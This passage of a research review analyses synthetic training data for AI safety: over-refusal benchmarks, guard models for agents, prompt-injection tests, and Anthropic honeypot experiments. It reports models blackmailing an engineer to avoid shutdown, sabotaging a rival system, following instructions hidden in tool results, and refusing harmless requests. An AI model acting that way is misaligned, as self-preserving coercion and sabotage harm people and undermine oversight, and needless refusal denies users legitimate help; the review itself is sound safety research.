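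Researchers can build tests for such framing with the same methods that produce attacks. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) has a language model add several suspicious features to a harmless request without changing what it asks for. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to find harmless-looking instructions that models refuse. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate reached 75% on instructions evolved from harmful prompts, though some of these instructions may have kept part of the original harm.

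### OR-Bench and its hard subset

OR-Bench is much larger and less dependent on wordplay. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. The model then rewrote each one into five prompts that should be harmless but still provoke refusals. Three other language models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and a rejected rewrite could still be included if an unmoderated model's answer to it was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a subset called Hard-1K of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. It also has a separate set of 600 harmful prompts.

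OR-Bench instructed Mixtral to avoid fictional or theoretical framing and reassuring words such as "legal" when writing prompts. This made the prompts more varied, but it also makes OR-Bench a poor test for the over-refusal most likely to follow from tactic composition. A model that has learned to refuse harmless role play would encounter little of it in the benchmark.

Some of the supposedly harmless prompts are also harmful. The three voting models accepted 16% of the harmful prompts in a labelled sample. Cui and colleagues calculate that, if 10% of the rewrites were harmful before filtering, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be:

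(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) ≈ 1.8%

At a rate of 1.8%, a set of 80,000 would contain more than 1,400 harmful prompts, which is more than the total number of prompts in Hard-1K. The harmful share of Hard-1K could be well above 1.8%, because it consists of prompts that several models refused, and harmful prompts are more likely to be refused. *DDOR* (2026) cites a question about how to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. Refusing to answer it is correct, but the benchmark counts the refusal as an error.

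This contamination also affects comparisons between models. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses prompts in Hard-1K. Most of these models probably did become safer by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones, but mislabelled prompts would also raise the correlation.

The full set has the opposite weakness, since newer models rarely refuse its prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that these prompts lie close to plainly harmless ones in the internal representations of two open models, while Hard-1K prompts lie closer to harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, and concluded that a model can look well calibrated on one benchmark and over-refuse on another.

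### Harmless look-alikes as training data

Contrastive benign prompts are the most direct remedy because they show the model which features do not justify a refusal. Xue and colleagues tested how closely these prompts need to match the harmful ones. In each run, they fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had no built-in refusals, keeping the harmful prompts the same and changing only the harmless ones. One run used about 22,000 general instructions, and another used 248 harmless prompts made by removing the harm from the harmful prompts. The table gives results in per cent, and lower is better throughout.

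| Harmless training data | Refusals: ordinary dialogue (Koala) | Refusals: school mathematics | Refusals: OR-Bench-Hard-1K | ASR: SORRY-Bench | ASR: HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| 22,000 general prompts | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 248 matched prompts | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

The 248 matched prompts prevented far more wrong refusals than a general set almost 90 times as large, but raised attack success by a few points. Even with the matched prompts, the model refused more than three times as often on OR-Bench-Hard-1K as it had before fine-tuning. The model trained with general prompts also refused nearly all school mathematics problems, so its over-refusal was unusually severe, and matched prompts may help less in a better-balanced training recipe.

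The matched prompts weakened safety more when Xue and colleagues trained with rewards instead of imitation. Compared with general prompts, they lowered refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard-1K from 98.5% to 57.1%, but raised the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.2% to 25.3%.

The model also refuses more harmless requests when the harmless training prompts match the harmful ones less closely. With looser rewrites of the harmless prompts, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%, while the ASR on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Subtle harmful prompts have no alarming words to delete, so writing a closely matched harmless version would require changing a detail that affects the consequences, like the expired legal hold in the server example.

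In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used adversarial search to produce 16,000 benign prompts that resemble dangerous ones, in 44 categories. One language model writes a prompt and another judges whether it is actually dangerous. The pipeline keeps the prompt if at least one of several models refuses it and a final check classifies it as harmless. The training responses distinguish the safe reading of the request from the unsafe one, answer the safe one in detail and warn about the other.

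They fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The general examples came from the Tülu 3 mixture, which already contains safety data. In the table, refusals are the percentage of harmless prompts that a model directly refused, and harmful answers are the percentage of harmful prompts that it fully complied with.

| Model | Training data | Refusals: OR-Bench-Hard-1K | Refusals: FalseReject test | Harmful answers: SORRY-Bench |
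|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | General | 55.4 | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | General + FalseReject | 35.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 46.7 | 34.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General + FalseReject | 22.5 | 0.8 | 5.3 |

Refusals almost disappeared on the same-generator test but fell by only 20 to 24 points on OR-Bench-Hard-1K. Same-generator tests can therefore understate over-refusal as well as attack success. Part of the gap comes from the mislabelled items in Hard-1K, which a good model should refuse.

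The scoring also makes it hard to tell how well the models separate harmful from harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues count a safe partial answer as a success on both kinds of prompt. A model that answered every sensitive prompt with some safe information and a warning would get a perfect score without telling the two kinds apart. Such a model might be useful, but a user with an ordinary question would not get a full answer.

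Another of their experiments suggests that much of the training's effect came from the responses. A Llama 3 8B model trained only on general reasoning examples complied fully with 82.9% of AdvBench's harmful prompts. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples with written reasoning reduced this to zero, although every prompt in FalseReject is meant to be harmless. The model must have learned caution from responses that discuss possible misuse.

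Kim and Kim also reduced over-refusal by changing the training responses, without adding harmless look-alikes. When the explanations in their training set named the specific act that made a request harmful, Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 66% when the explanations were generic. Compliance with harmful prompts rose by one point on AdvBench and three points on a second set. A developer who switches to subtle prompts could therefore use explanations that name the hidden harm, though this experiment did not test such prompts.

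### Partial answers in place of refusals

Contrastive examples cannot help when an honest user and a criminal would send exactly the same words, but the model can still choose how much to say. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to make this choice. The work began with the inconsistent behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model trained to either comply or refuse. When asked in dry technical language for the electrical values needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge at a distance, o3 gave full details, but it refused a request for the same values that opened more bluntly.

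The new method first teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

r = h × s

The safety score s falls with the severity of any violation, and h measures helpfulness, including useful warnings and alternatives. Suppose a dangerous full answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model gets the highest reward by giving the general explanation, and training no longer requires deciding whether the user is honest.

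Yuan and colleagues compared two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other trained on safe completions. They sampled four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Human reviewers, working without OpenAI's policy, assessed responses to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

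These results are promising for honest users but do not include a separate over-refusal rate. On a helpfulness scale from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4, the safe-completion model improved slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts. It improved most, by more than one point, on malicious prompts, where safety advice alone scores 2. Some of the prompts labeled malicious may have come from honest users, since the classifier tended to label ambiguous prompts that way. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some harmless, the new model was about as safe and roughly half a point more helpful.

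The experiment shows another way to handle hidden intent, but it doesn't show that subtle training prompts are better, because it changed the reward rather than the subtlety of the prompts. Models also have to adjust partial answers to the user's purpose, which they do unreliably. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on versions of the same task with harmless, dual-use and malicious intent. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across the versions, and some changed their response after a minor paraphrase.

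### Honest users refused for each attack stopped

A one-point rise in over-refusal looks small next to a large drop in ASR, but harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. The numbers are invented, but they show how the two rates combine. There are 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. If over-refusal rises by one point across all harmless requests, the model refuses 9,990 more of them. If the ASR falls by ten points, it stops 100 attacks, so it refuses about 100 honest requests for each attack stopped. With b as the share of harmful requests, the general formula is:

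Honest requests refused per attack stopped = ((1 − b) / b) × (rise in over-refusal / fall in ASR)

| Fall in ASR | Honest requests refused per attack stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 999 |
| 10 points | 100 |
| 50 points | 20 |
| 100 points | 10 |

Even a defence that cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero would refuse ten honest requests for every attack it stopped. Those refusals are easy to justify if they prevent a biological attack, but hard to justify if they only prevent an insult.

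The calculation assumes that over-refusal rises on all harmless requests, but XSTest and OR-Bench measure it only on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If such prompts make up 2% of harmless traffic and the one-point rise affects only them, the model refuses about 200 more requests, or two for each attack stopped by a ten-point fall in ASR. Subtle data could increase the share of harmless traffic at risk of refusal, because its harmful prompts resemble ordinary work. If that share were 20%, the same one-point rise would cause about 2,000 more refusals, or 20 per attack stopped. Only measurements on live traffic can show how large the share is.

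## Agents and guard models trained on simulated trajectories

A chat model has to find the harm in the text of a request. An agent can also cause harm through the order of its steps, even when each step would be harmless alone. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a lighting tool for a graphics program with version R580 of a driver. The agent later plans to install version R590 on the same machine to train a model. Updating a driver is routine, but this update would break the lighting tool. The user means no harm, and no step contains a trigger cue.

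Four of the nine risk types in *LPS-Bench*, a benchmark of 570 simulated computer tasks, involve no malicious user. In these, the agent overlooks a dependency between subtasks, follows an instruction too literally, guesses a missing detail, or wastes resources through poor planning. The other five types involve an adversary, who might split a harmful goal into subtasks that look innocent. Recording such failures in real systems is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so developers simulate them.

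### Simulating trajectories and labelling their parts

Xiong and colleagues built a training set for a guard model without running any real tools. For each scenario, a manager language model assigns tasks to other models: one writes the user's instruction, another invents the tools, and a third sets the criterion for safe behaviour. If the scenario needs an attack hidden in a file or an email, another model decides where to put it. Many of the scenarios are subtle because the generation prompt requires harmful aims to sound like ordinary work.

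A large Qwen model without safety restrictions then plays the agent, and a simulator makes up the result of each tool call. A reviewer model checks that the trajectory fits the task, contains the intended risk and is complete. If the trajectory fails, the pipeline tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

GPT-5.5 then cut the accepted trajectories at important decision points, labelled the part before each cut and summarised what came after it. This produced 75,180 training examples:

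| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The task can continue without harm | 34,100 |
| Unsafe | The steps so far show that harm will follow | 18,665 |
| Potentially unsafe | There is a real risk, but no explicit harmful intent | 22,415 |

The 22,415 potentially unsafe examples are the closest to subtle data, but the finished guard stops the agent only when it outputs "unsafe" and lets the agent continue on the other two labels. So about 75% of the examples, including all the potentially unsafe ones, teach the guard to let the agent continue. They may help mainly by preventing false alarms, much as contrastive benign prompts do for chat models.

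Some of GPT-5.5's labels are probably debatable, since human annotators also disagreed about some of the generated trajectories in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*.

### Training the guard to look ahead

The guard, called Vanguard, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Before each action, it writes a short prediction of what the agent will do next and then uses this prediction to choose a label. In training, it writes eight predictions for each partial trajectory and eight verdicts for each prediction. A verdict earns 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the correct format. The reward for a prediction is:

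r = 0.5 × (similarity to the recorded continuation) + 0.5 × (average reward of the verdicts based on it)

Suppose one prediction describes the agent's next steps accurately but omits the deletion of protected files. It might score 0.8 for similarity but lead to wrong verdicts that score 0.2 on average, so its reward is the average of the two, 0.5. A less accurate prediction that mentions the deletion might score 0.6 for similarity and 0.9 for verdicts, for a reward of 0.75. The guard therefore learns to predict the events that matter for the verdict.

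### Results on four outside benchmarks

Xiong and colleagues attached the guard to an agent based on Qwen3-32B and tested it on four public benchmarks: AgentDojo, which hides instructions in tool results; Agent-SafetyBench, which covers a wide range of unsafe tool use; AgentLAB, which spreads attacks over many turns; and LPS-Bench. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, and its last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed.

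| Guard | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench | Mean ASR | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 84.2 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 6.6 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 32.3 | 16.0 | 58.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8.0 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 | 16.9 | 61.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.8 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 38.1 | 17.9 | 58.8 |
| Vanguard | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 68.0 |

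Vanguard had the lowest ASR on every benchmark. Its mean was 7.1%, compared with 23.0% for the six alternatives that Xiong and colleagues tested, but that average includes a prompting technique that barely helped, with an ASR of 37.4%. The best alternative was Qwen3-8B without the new training, at 16.0%. Monitoring the agent with the original model therefore achieved about 73% of the total reduction, and the new training achieved the rest.

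Most of this further gain came from LPS-Bench, where the ASR fell from 32.3% to 7.5%. On the other three benchmarks, the mean ASR fell only from 10.6% to 7.0%. Agent-SafetyBench improved by six points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 8. The improvements on AgentDojo and AgentLAB were small enough that they could be due to chance.

The agent completed 66 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with or without Vanguard, and 57 with the original Qwen3-8B as guard. This difference could also be due to chance. Xiong and colleagues did not measure harmless work on the other benchmarks, so a guard that interrupted too much legitimate work on LPS-Bench would still get a good score there.

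The guard also needs much of a trajectory before its predictions become useful. The mean ASR on AgentDojo, AgentLAB and LPS-Bench was 28.0% when the guard received only the first quarter of the trajectory, 17.5% when it received half, and 7.2% when it received all of it. On LPS-Bench, when both models received only the first quarter, Vanguard had an ASR of 49.8%, worse than the 33.2% of the general guard model Qwen3Guard.

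### Shared risk categories

The four benchmarks have different authors from the training set, but they are not fully independent of it. Xiong and colleagues sort risks by whether they originate with the user, the environment or the agent. Under agent risks, they list overlooked dependencies, overly literal obedience, wrong assumptions and inefficient plans, citing Agent-SafetyBench and LPS-Bench. This list matches, almost word for word, the four LPS-Bench risk types that don't involve a malicious user.

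The pipelines are similar too. In LPS-Bench, an orchestrator model coordinates three others, which write the instruction, the simulated tools and the safety criterion. The JANUS manager assigns the same three jobs. Both generation prompts begin by describing a red-team test, a deliberate search for failures in how safely an agent plans. Researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory worked on both projects, though the teams share no authors.

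LPS-Bench may be closer to a same-generator test than its separate authorship suggests, but this is an inference. Neither paper says that this overlap affected the scores, and nothing in *JANUS* indicates that LPS-Bench cases entered the training set. The results fit the inference, since the only two clear gains over the original Qwen3-8B are on the two benchmarks that Xiong and colleagues cite for this list. But these gains have other possible explanations. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases, so a small gain is easier to detect there, and LPS-Bench left the most room for improvement.

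If the overlap between the two taxonomies explains the gain, the gain should be largest on the four risk types they share. Separate scores for the nine LPS-Bench risk types would help to settle this, but Xiong and colleagues report only the total.

The sources for the training taxonomy also include AgentDojo, for attacks that come through the environment. AgentLAB is not among them, so it is the most independent of the four by this measure. Vanguard's advantage over the original Qwen3-8B on AgentLAB was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +8.

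### The effect of the reward

The ablations in *JANUS* change how the guard learns and leave the subtlety of the examples alone. They still say something about the data, because they can be compared with the original model:

| Guard | ASR: AgentDojo | ASR: AgentLAB | ASR: LPS-Bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 6.6 | 12.3 | 32.3 | 58.8 |
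| Trained on verdicts only | 9.2 | 14.3 | 21.1 | 52.6 |
| Trained on predictions and verdicts separately | 10.4 | 17.5 | 48.4 | 63.9 |
| Vanguard | 5.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 68.0 |

A guard trained on verdicts alone failed less often than the original model on LPS-Bench, the benchmark most similar to the training data, but did no better on AgentDojo or AgentLAB. Training the two skills separately gave a higher ASR than the original model on all three benchmarks. So the simulated trajectories were of little use by themselves, and the good results on outside benchmarks depended on the reward that links predictions to verdicts. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

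When Xiong and colleagues gave the verdicts a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5 in the prediction reward, the mean attack success rate on the three benchmarks fell from 7.2% to 3.4%. The share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 68.0% to 46.4%.

These experiments show that a guard trained entirely in simulation can work on benchmarks that other teams built, but not that subtle scenarios were necessary. Testing this would require training a second guard with the same reward on an equal number of trajectories that come from the same pipeline but contain obvious harm. An easier test would be to replace the 22,415 potentially unsafe examples with more of the other two kinds.

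### AgentDoG on familiar and unfamiliar trajectories

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trained a guard model to read a whole trajectory and decide whether the agent did something unsafe at any point. To generate training data, the researchers randomly selected one source of risk, one way for the agent to fail and one kind of harm, and had language models write a trajectory that combined them. The agent acted unsafely in some trajectories and responded safely in others, so the presence of a risk did not determine the label. The researchers generated more than 100,000 trajectories and kept the roughly 52% that passed quality checks.

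The researchers tested the guard on ATBench, which came from the same pipeline as the training data but used tools absent from it. They also tested it on R-Judge and the safety part of ASSEBench, two human-labelled collections built by other teams. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training.

| Base model | R-Judge | ASSEBench | ATBench (same generator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.4 → 91.8 | 60.9 → 80.4 | 61.6 → 92.8 |
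| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.4 → 91.7 | 58.8 → 79.8 | 59.4 → 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7 → 78.2 | 55.2 → 81.1 | 49.6 → 87.6 |

The average gain was 32 points on ATBench, 24 on R-Judge and 22 on ASSEBench. Training on simulated trajectories therefore clearly helped on the two outside collections, but the gains there were 8 to 10 points smaller than on ATBench, which came from the same generator as the training data, even though its tools were unfamiliar.

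*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a later version of ATBench, enlarged to 1,000 trajectories, on which the original 4B guard scored 64.0% instead of 92.8%. Its lead over its base model shrank from 31 points to 8. GPT-5.2 also fell, from 90.0% to 69.0%, but Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 76%. So a guard can do very well on one set of trajectories from a pipeline and much worse on the next.

For AgentDoG 1.5, the researchers selected only about 1,000 training examples. They scored each candidate by the inner product of its gradient with a direction meant to make the model more likely to recognise a risk than to miss it, and kept the highest-scoring ones. The new 4B guard scored 72.4% on the enlarged ATBench, eight points more than the old one, but barely improved on R-Judge, from 91.8% to 92.2%. The effect of the data selection is unknown because the new guard also has a newer base model, and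 the researchers give no score for a guard trained on the full pool of candidates.

The researchers also tried the new guard as a final check before an agent's reply reaches the user. On 260 cases from AgentHazard, an outside benchmark, the 4B guard cut unsafe replies from 109 to 70, while Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard stopped none. On 35 cases from another benchmark, the new guard let through 15 unsafe replies and Llama Guard 3 let through 14. The results do not include how often the new guard blocked harmless replies. A check on the final reply also cannot undo what the agent has already done with its tools.

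### Transfer between trajectory datasets

Wang and colleagues warn in *DRAFT* that synthetic trajectories may contain patterns specific to their generator, which could make guards trained on them less reliable on real records. They add that automatic filtering can remove borderline cases, which a guard needs to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior.

Wang and colleagues' own experiments illustrate the first problem. They used AuraGen, a fully synthetic dataset made by generating harmless trajectories and then inserting risks into them. Qwen3-8B, with ordinary fine-tuning on AuraGen, reached 90.5% accuracy on test trajectories from the same dataset. But a guard trained this way on AuraGen gave nearly the same answer for every trajectory when tested on ASSEBench.

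Their alternative, DRAFT, compresses the trajectory into a short internal representation before the model gives its verdict. It still worked on ASSEBench when trained on the same AuraGen data. As with JANUS, the training method strongly affected whether what the model learned from simulated data carried over.

Guards trained on ASSEBench did well on R-Judge with either method, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the close similarity between the two datasets. The two outside results for AgentDoG are therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

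### Fine-tuning the agent itself

Guard models leave the agent unchanged, but *AgentDoG 1.5* also includes experiments in which the researchers trained the agent itself, a 4B version of Qwen3.5. They took harmless simulated trajectories and inserted a risk into the user's request, a tool description, a tool call or a tool result. A language model then wrote a safe continuation, in which the agent declined the harmful part and, where possible, finished the rest of the task.

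The AgentDoG 1.5 guard checked whether each continuation handled the risk properly, and 28,705 of the 32,787 examples passed. The researchers mixed the passing examples with 50,000 harmless trajectories from public collections to discourage needless refusals.

They tested the agent on several benchmarks from other teams. AgentHarm contains openly harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, and its harm score measures how far the agent carries out the harmful ones. AgentSecurityBench, AgentDojo and AgentDyn test the agent against attacks such as prompt injection. All figures are percentages, with lower being better in the first three columns and higher being better in the others.

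| Training | AgentHarm harm score | ASR: AgentSecurityBench | ASR: AgentDojo | Harmless score: AgentHarm | Harmless tasks: AgentDojo | Harmless tasks: AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 57.5 | 90.4 | 10.5 | 83.6 | 77.2 | 49.4 |
| Harmless data only | 45.6 | 85.2 | 4.8 | 63.2 | 36.1 | 25.0 |
| Harmless + unfiltered safety data | 31.9 | 34.7 | 0.5 | 86.5 | 38.5 | 6.1 |
| Harmless + filtered safety data | 20.3 | 23.8 | 0.7 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 6.1 |
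| Rewards only | 28.5 | 65.0 | 4.6 | 64.9 | 80.5 | 19.4 |
| Filtered data, then rewards | 18.0 | 46.8 | 2.8 | 84.2 | 53.0 | 22.8 |

The simulated safety data made the agent much safer on AgentHarm and AgentSecurityBench, even compared with training on harmless data alone. On AgentDyn, however, the safety data reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 25.0% to 6.1%, which leaves it of little use even if it resists attacks well. This problem did not appear on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, so the choice of benchmark matters as much for agents as it does for over-refusal in chat models.

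On AgentDojo, training on harmless trajectories alone cut the share of tasks completed from 77.2% to 36.1%, so the safety data did not cause the loss of ability. The same training also cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 10.5% to 4.8%, although these trajectories contained no safety examples. An agent that has become worse at using tools may also be worse at carrying out an attacker's instructions, which makes it look more robust.

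Harmless data had a similar effect on Agent-SafetyBench. The share of safe outcomes rose from 34.4% to 49.3% with harmless data alone, stayed at 49.3% with the unfiltered safety data, and reached 53.2% with the filtered data. Without the run on harmless data, the whole increase would have appeared to come from the safety examples.

Only the comparison between filtered and unfiltered data isolates a property of the safety examples. Filtering out about 12% of these examples lowered the AgentHarm harm score from 31.9% to 20.3%. But the filter selected examples in which the risk was handled well, whether it was obvious or subtle. The result therefore supports training on better demonstrations of safe behaviour, but doesn't show whether the risks need to be subtle.

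The researchers also trained agents with rewards in 15,222 simulated tasks. With U as the score for completing the task and S as the guard's safety score, the reward in a task with a hidden attack was:

R = 0.25 × U × S + 0.25 × S + 0.5 × U

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that finishes the task and ignores the attack earns 1. One that finishes the task but also obeys the attacker earns 0.5, and one that safely refuses to do anything earns 0.25. This reward discourages needless refusal, but it also gives a finished task with a successful attack a higher score than a safe refusal.

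The results fit these incentives. Adding reward-based training after training on the filtered data raised the share of AgentDyn tasks completed from 6.1% to 22.8%, still less than half the original agent's 49.4%. The attack success rate on AgentSecurityBench also rose, from 23.8% to 46.8%.

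## A developer's comparison of training scenarios close to and far from the test

The AgentDoG 1.5 experiments varied the quality of the demonstrations but not the kind of scenario. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, varied both in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers fine-tuned Claude models on scenarios that closely resembled a safety test and on others that had little in common with it, and they compared several ways of writing the responses.

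The work followed 2025 experiments in which models from several developers did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's training had mostly failed to cover such behaviour, rather than rewarding it by accident. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tools. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

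Unlike the shortcut hypothesis, which is about misleading examples, this explanation is about missing ones. If it is right, developers need training data that cover more kinds of situation, whether or not each example is subtle.

### Near-copies of the honeypot tests

The main test averaged three honeypot evaluations, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. To train against it, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure. In one, an AI that assesses damaged ships is about to compete with a rival system for all the repair work in its region, and emails from the staff suggest sabotaging the rival through its diagnostic interface.

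Such a scenario is closer to caricatured data than to subtle data, because the emails openly propose sabotage. The harm is easy to recognise, but the scenario is still difficult because the sabotage would serve the AI's goal.

The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts, totalling 30 million tokens (word fragments), in which the AI turned down the unethical option in scenarios much like the test. After training on them, Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate, the average share of test runs in which it misbehaved, fell only from 22% to 15%.

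Training on responses that explained the AI's ethical reasons worked much better. To get these responses, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins. In the most effective version, they told the model to think about the role of AI agents in the world, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They then deleted these instructions before training, so that the model would learn to reason this way without being told to.

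| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Near-copies, correct behaviour only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, prompts not rewritten | 2% |
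| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten | 19% |

Both of the smaller sets of near-copies used the same kind of scenario and showed the right action, so the responses seem to account for 12 of the 19 points between 22% and 3%. Kim and Kim had similarly changed a model's behavior by altering only the wording of its refusals. The reasons in these datasets are explanations that a user can read, since none of the datasets included hidden reasoning.

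Part of the 12-point difference may come from the filter. The researchers discarded transcripts in which the AI took the unethical option. Without the extra instructions, this would have removed the scenarios most likely to make the model act unethically and kept those it already handled well. With the instructions, more of the difficult scenarios should have remained. Lee and colleagues found that training a model on prompts it already refuses barely helps, so the set made without the instructions may have failed partly for that reason. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set and got similar results, so the amount of data is an unlikely cause, but the scenarios left after filtering could still have differed.

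### Advice on someone else's dilemma

In the "difficult advice" data (the last three rows of the table), the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model only gives advice, and has no tools to misuse or goal of its own to protect.

In an example the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid wants to respond faster to ransomware. A rule requires human approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of network capacity, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks what higher threshold would be suitable. Claude declines to name one, points out that the earlier accident still matters, and suggests a tiered system that acts automatically only when a measure is easy to reverse.

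This prompt fits the definition of subtle data much better than the sabotage emails do. It contains no trigger cue, and the architect means well. The danger is a gradual loss of human control, which the model has to infer from the consequences of a technical setting.

Claude produced the dataset in six steps:

1. It divided its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
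2. It invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafted a prompt for each scenario.
4. It revised the prompt to make it more natural, for example by removing a user's introduction by name or an implausible amount of background.
5. It answered the prompt under extra instructions that encouraged responses in line with the constitution.
6. It reread the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer.

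Training on 3 million tokens of this material reduced the misalignment rate about as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, which is 28 times as much data. Leaving out step 4 raised the rate from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the error bars. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, so training on the unrevised answers lowered the rate by only three percentage points, compared with 21 for the full dataset. Scenarios that were subtle and far from the test therefore helped little without carefully written answers.

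Step 4 does not show that subtlety is unimportant, because the drafts were already about ambiguous dilemmas before that step made the prompts more natural and less repetitive. A test of subtlety would pair blunt requests with equally careful answers. One such request might come from an architect who wants to bypass the approval rule without telling the board. Kutasov and colleagues did not report such a test.

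The comparison with the near-copies also can't isolate the effect of distance from the test, because the two kinds of data differ in subtlety and in who faces the dilemma. The quality of the answers may differ too, since the detailed description mentions a final revision against the constitution only for the advice data. Better answers could account for much of the 28-fold difference.

Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the three honeypots, gives stronger support for training far from the test. On an older version of the assessment, the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of near-copies. Anthropic states that training on the near-copies did not improve results on this assessment, although it had a large effect on the honeypot results.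 The WildJailbreak models trained only on harmful prompts had a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. But the assessment is not fully independent of the advice data, because Anthropic designed both around how it wants Claude to behave.

These figures all come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller Haiku models. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers may get different results. They also do not discuss how often the trained models refused harmless requests. That would be worth measuring, because the architect in the power-grid example asked a legitimate question and did not get the number.

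### Unused tools, varied instructions and fiction

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the context around requests while keeping the requests the same. Their existing reinforcement learning tasks mostly consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. They added descriptions of tools the model never needed and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts were meant to describe a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable.

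Performance on the honeypots improved faster when the training mix included these tasks than when it contained only the simple chats. The results section describes the gain as small but significant, which seems safer than the introduction's claim that the tasks "substantially reduced" misalignment.

Because the users' messages stayed the same, this experiment is better evidence about scenarios than the comparison between near-copies and advice. It suggests that a model can learn more from a familiar harmful request when the request appears in unfamiliar surroundings. However, the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either change could be the cause. The excuses in the system prompts also made the requests harder to judge, and some of the gain could come from that difficulty.

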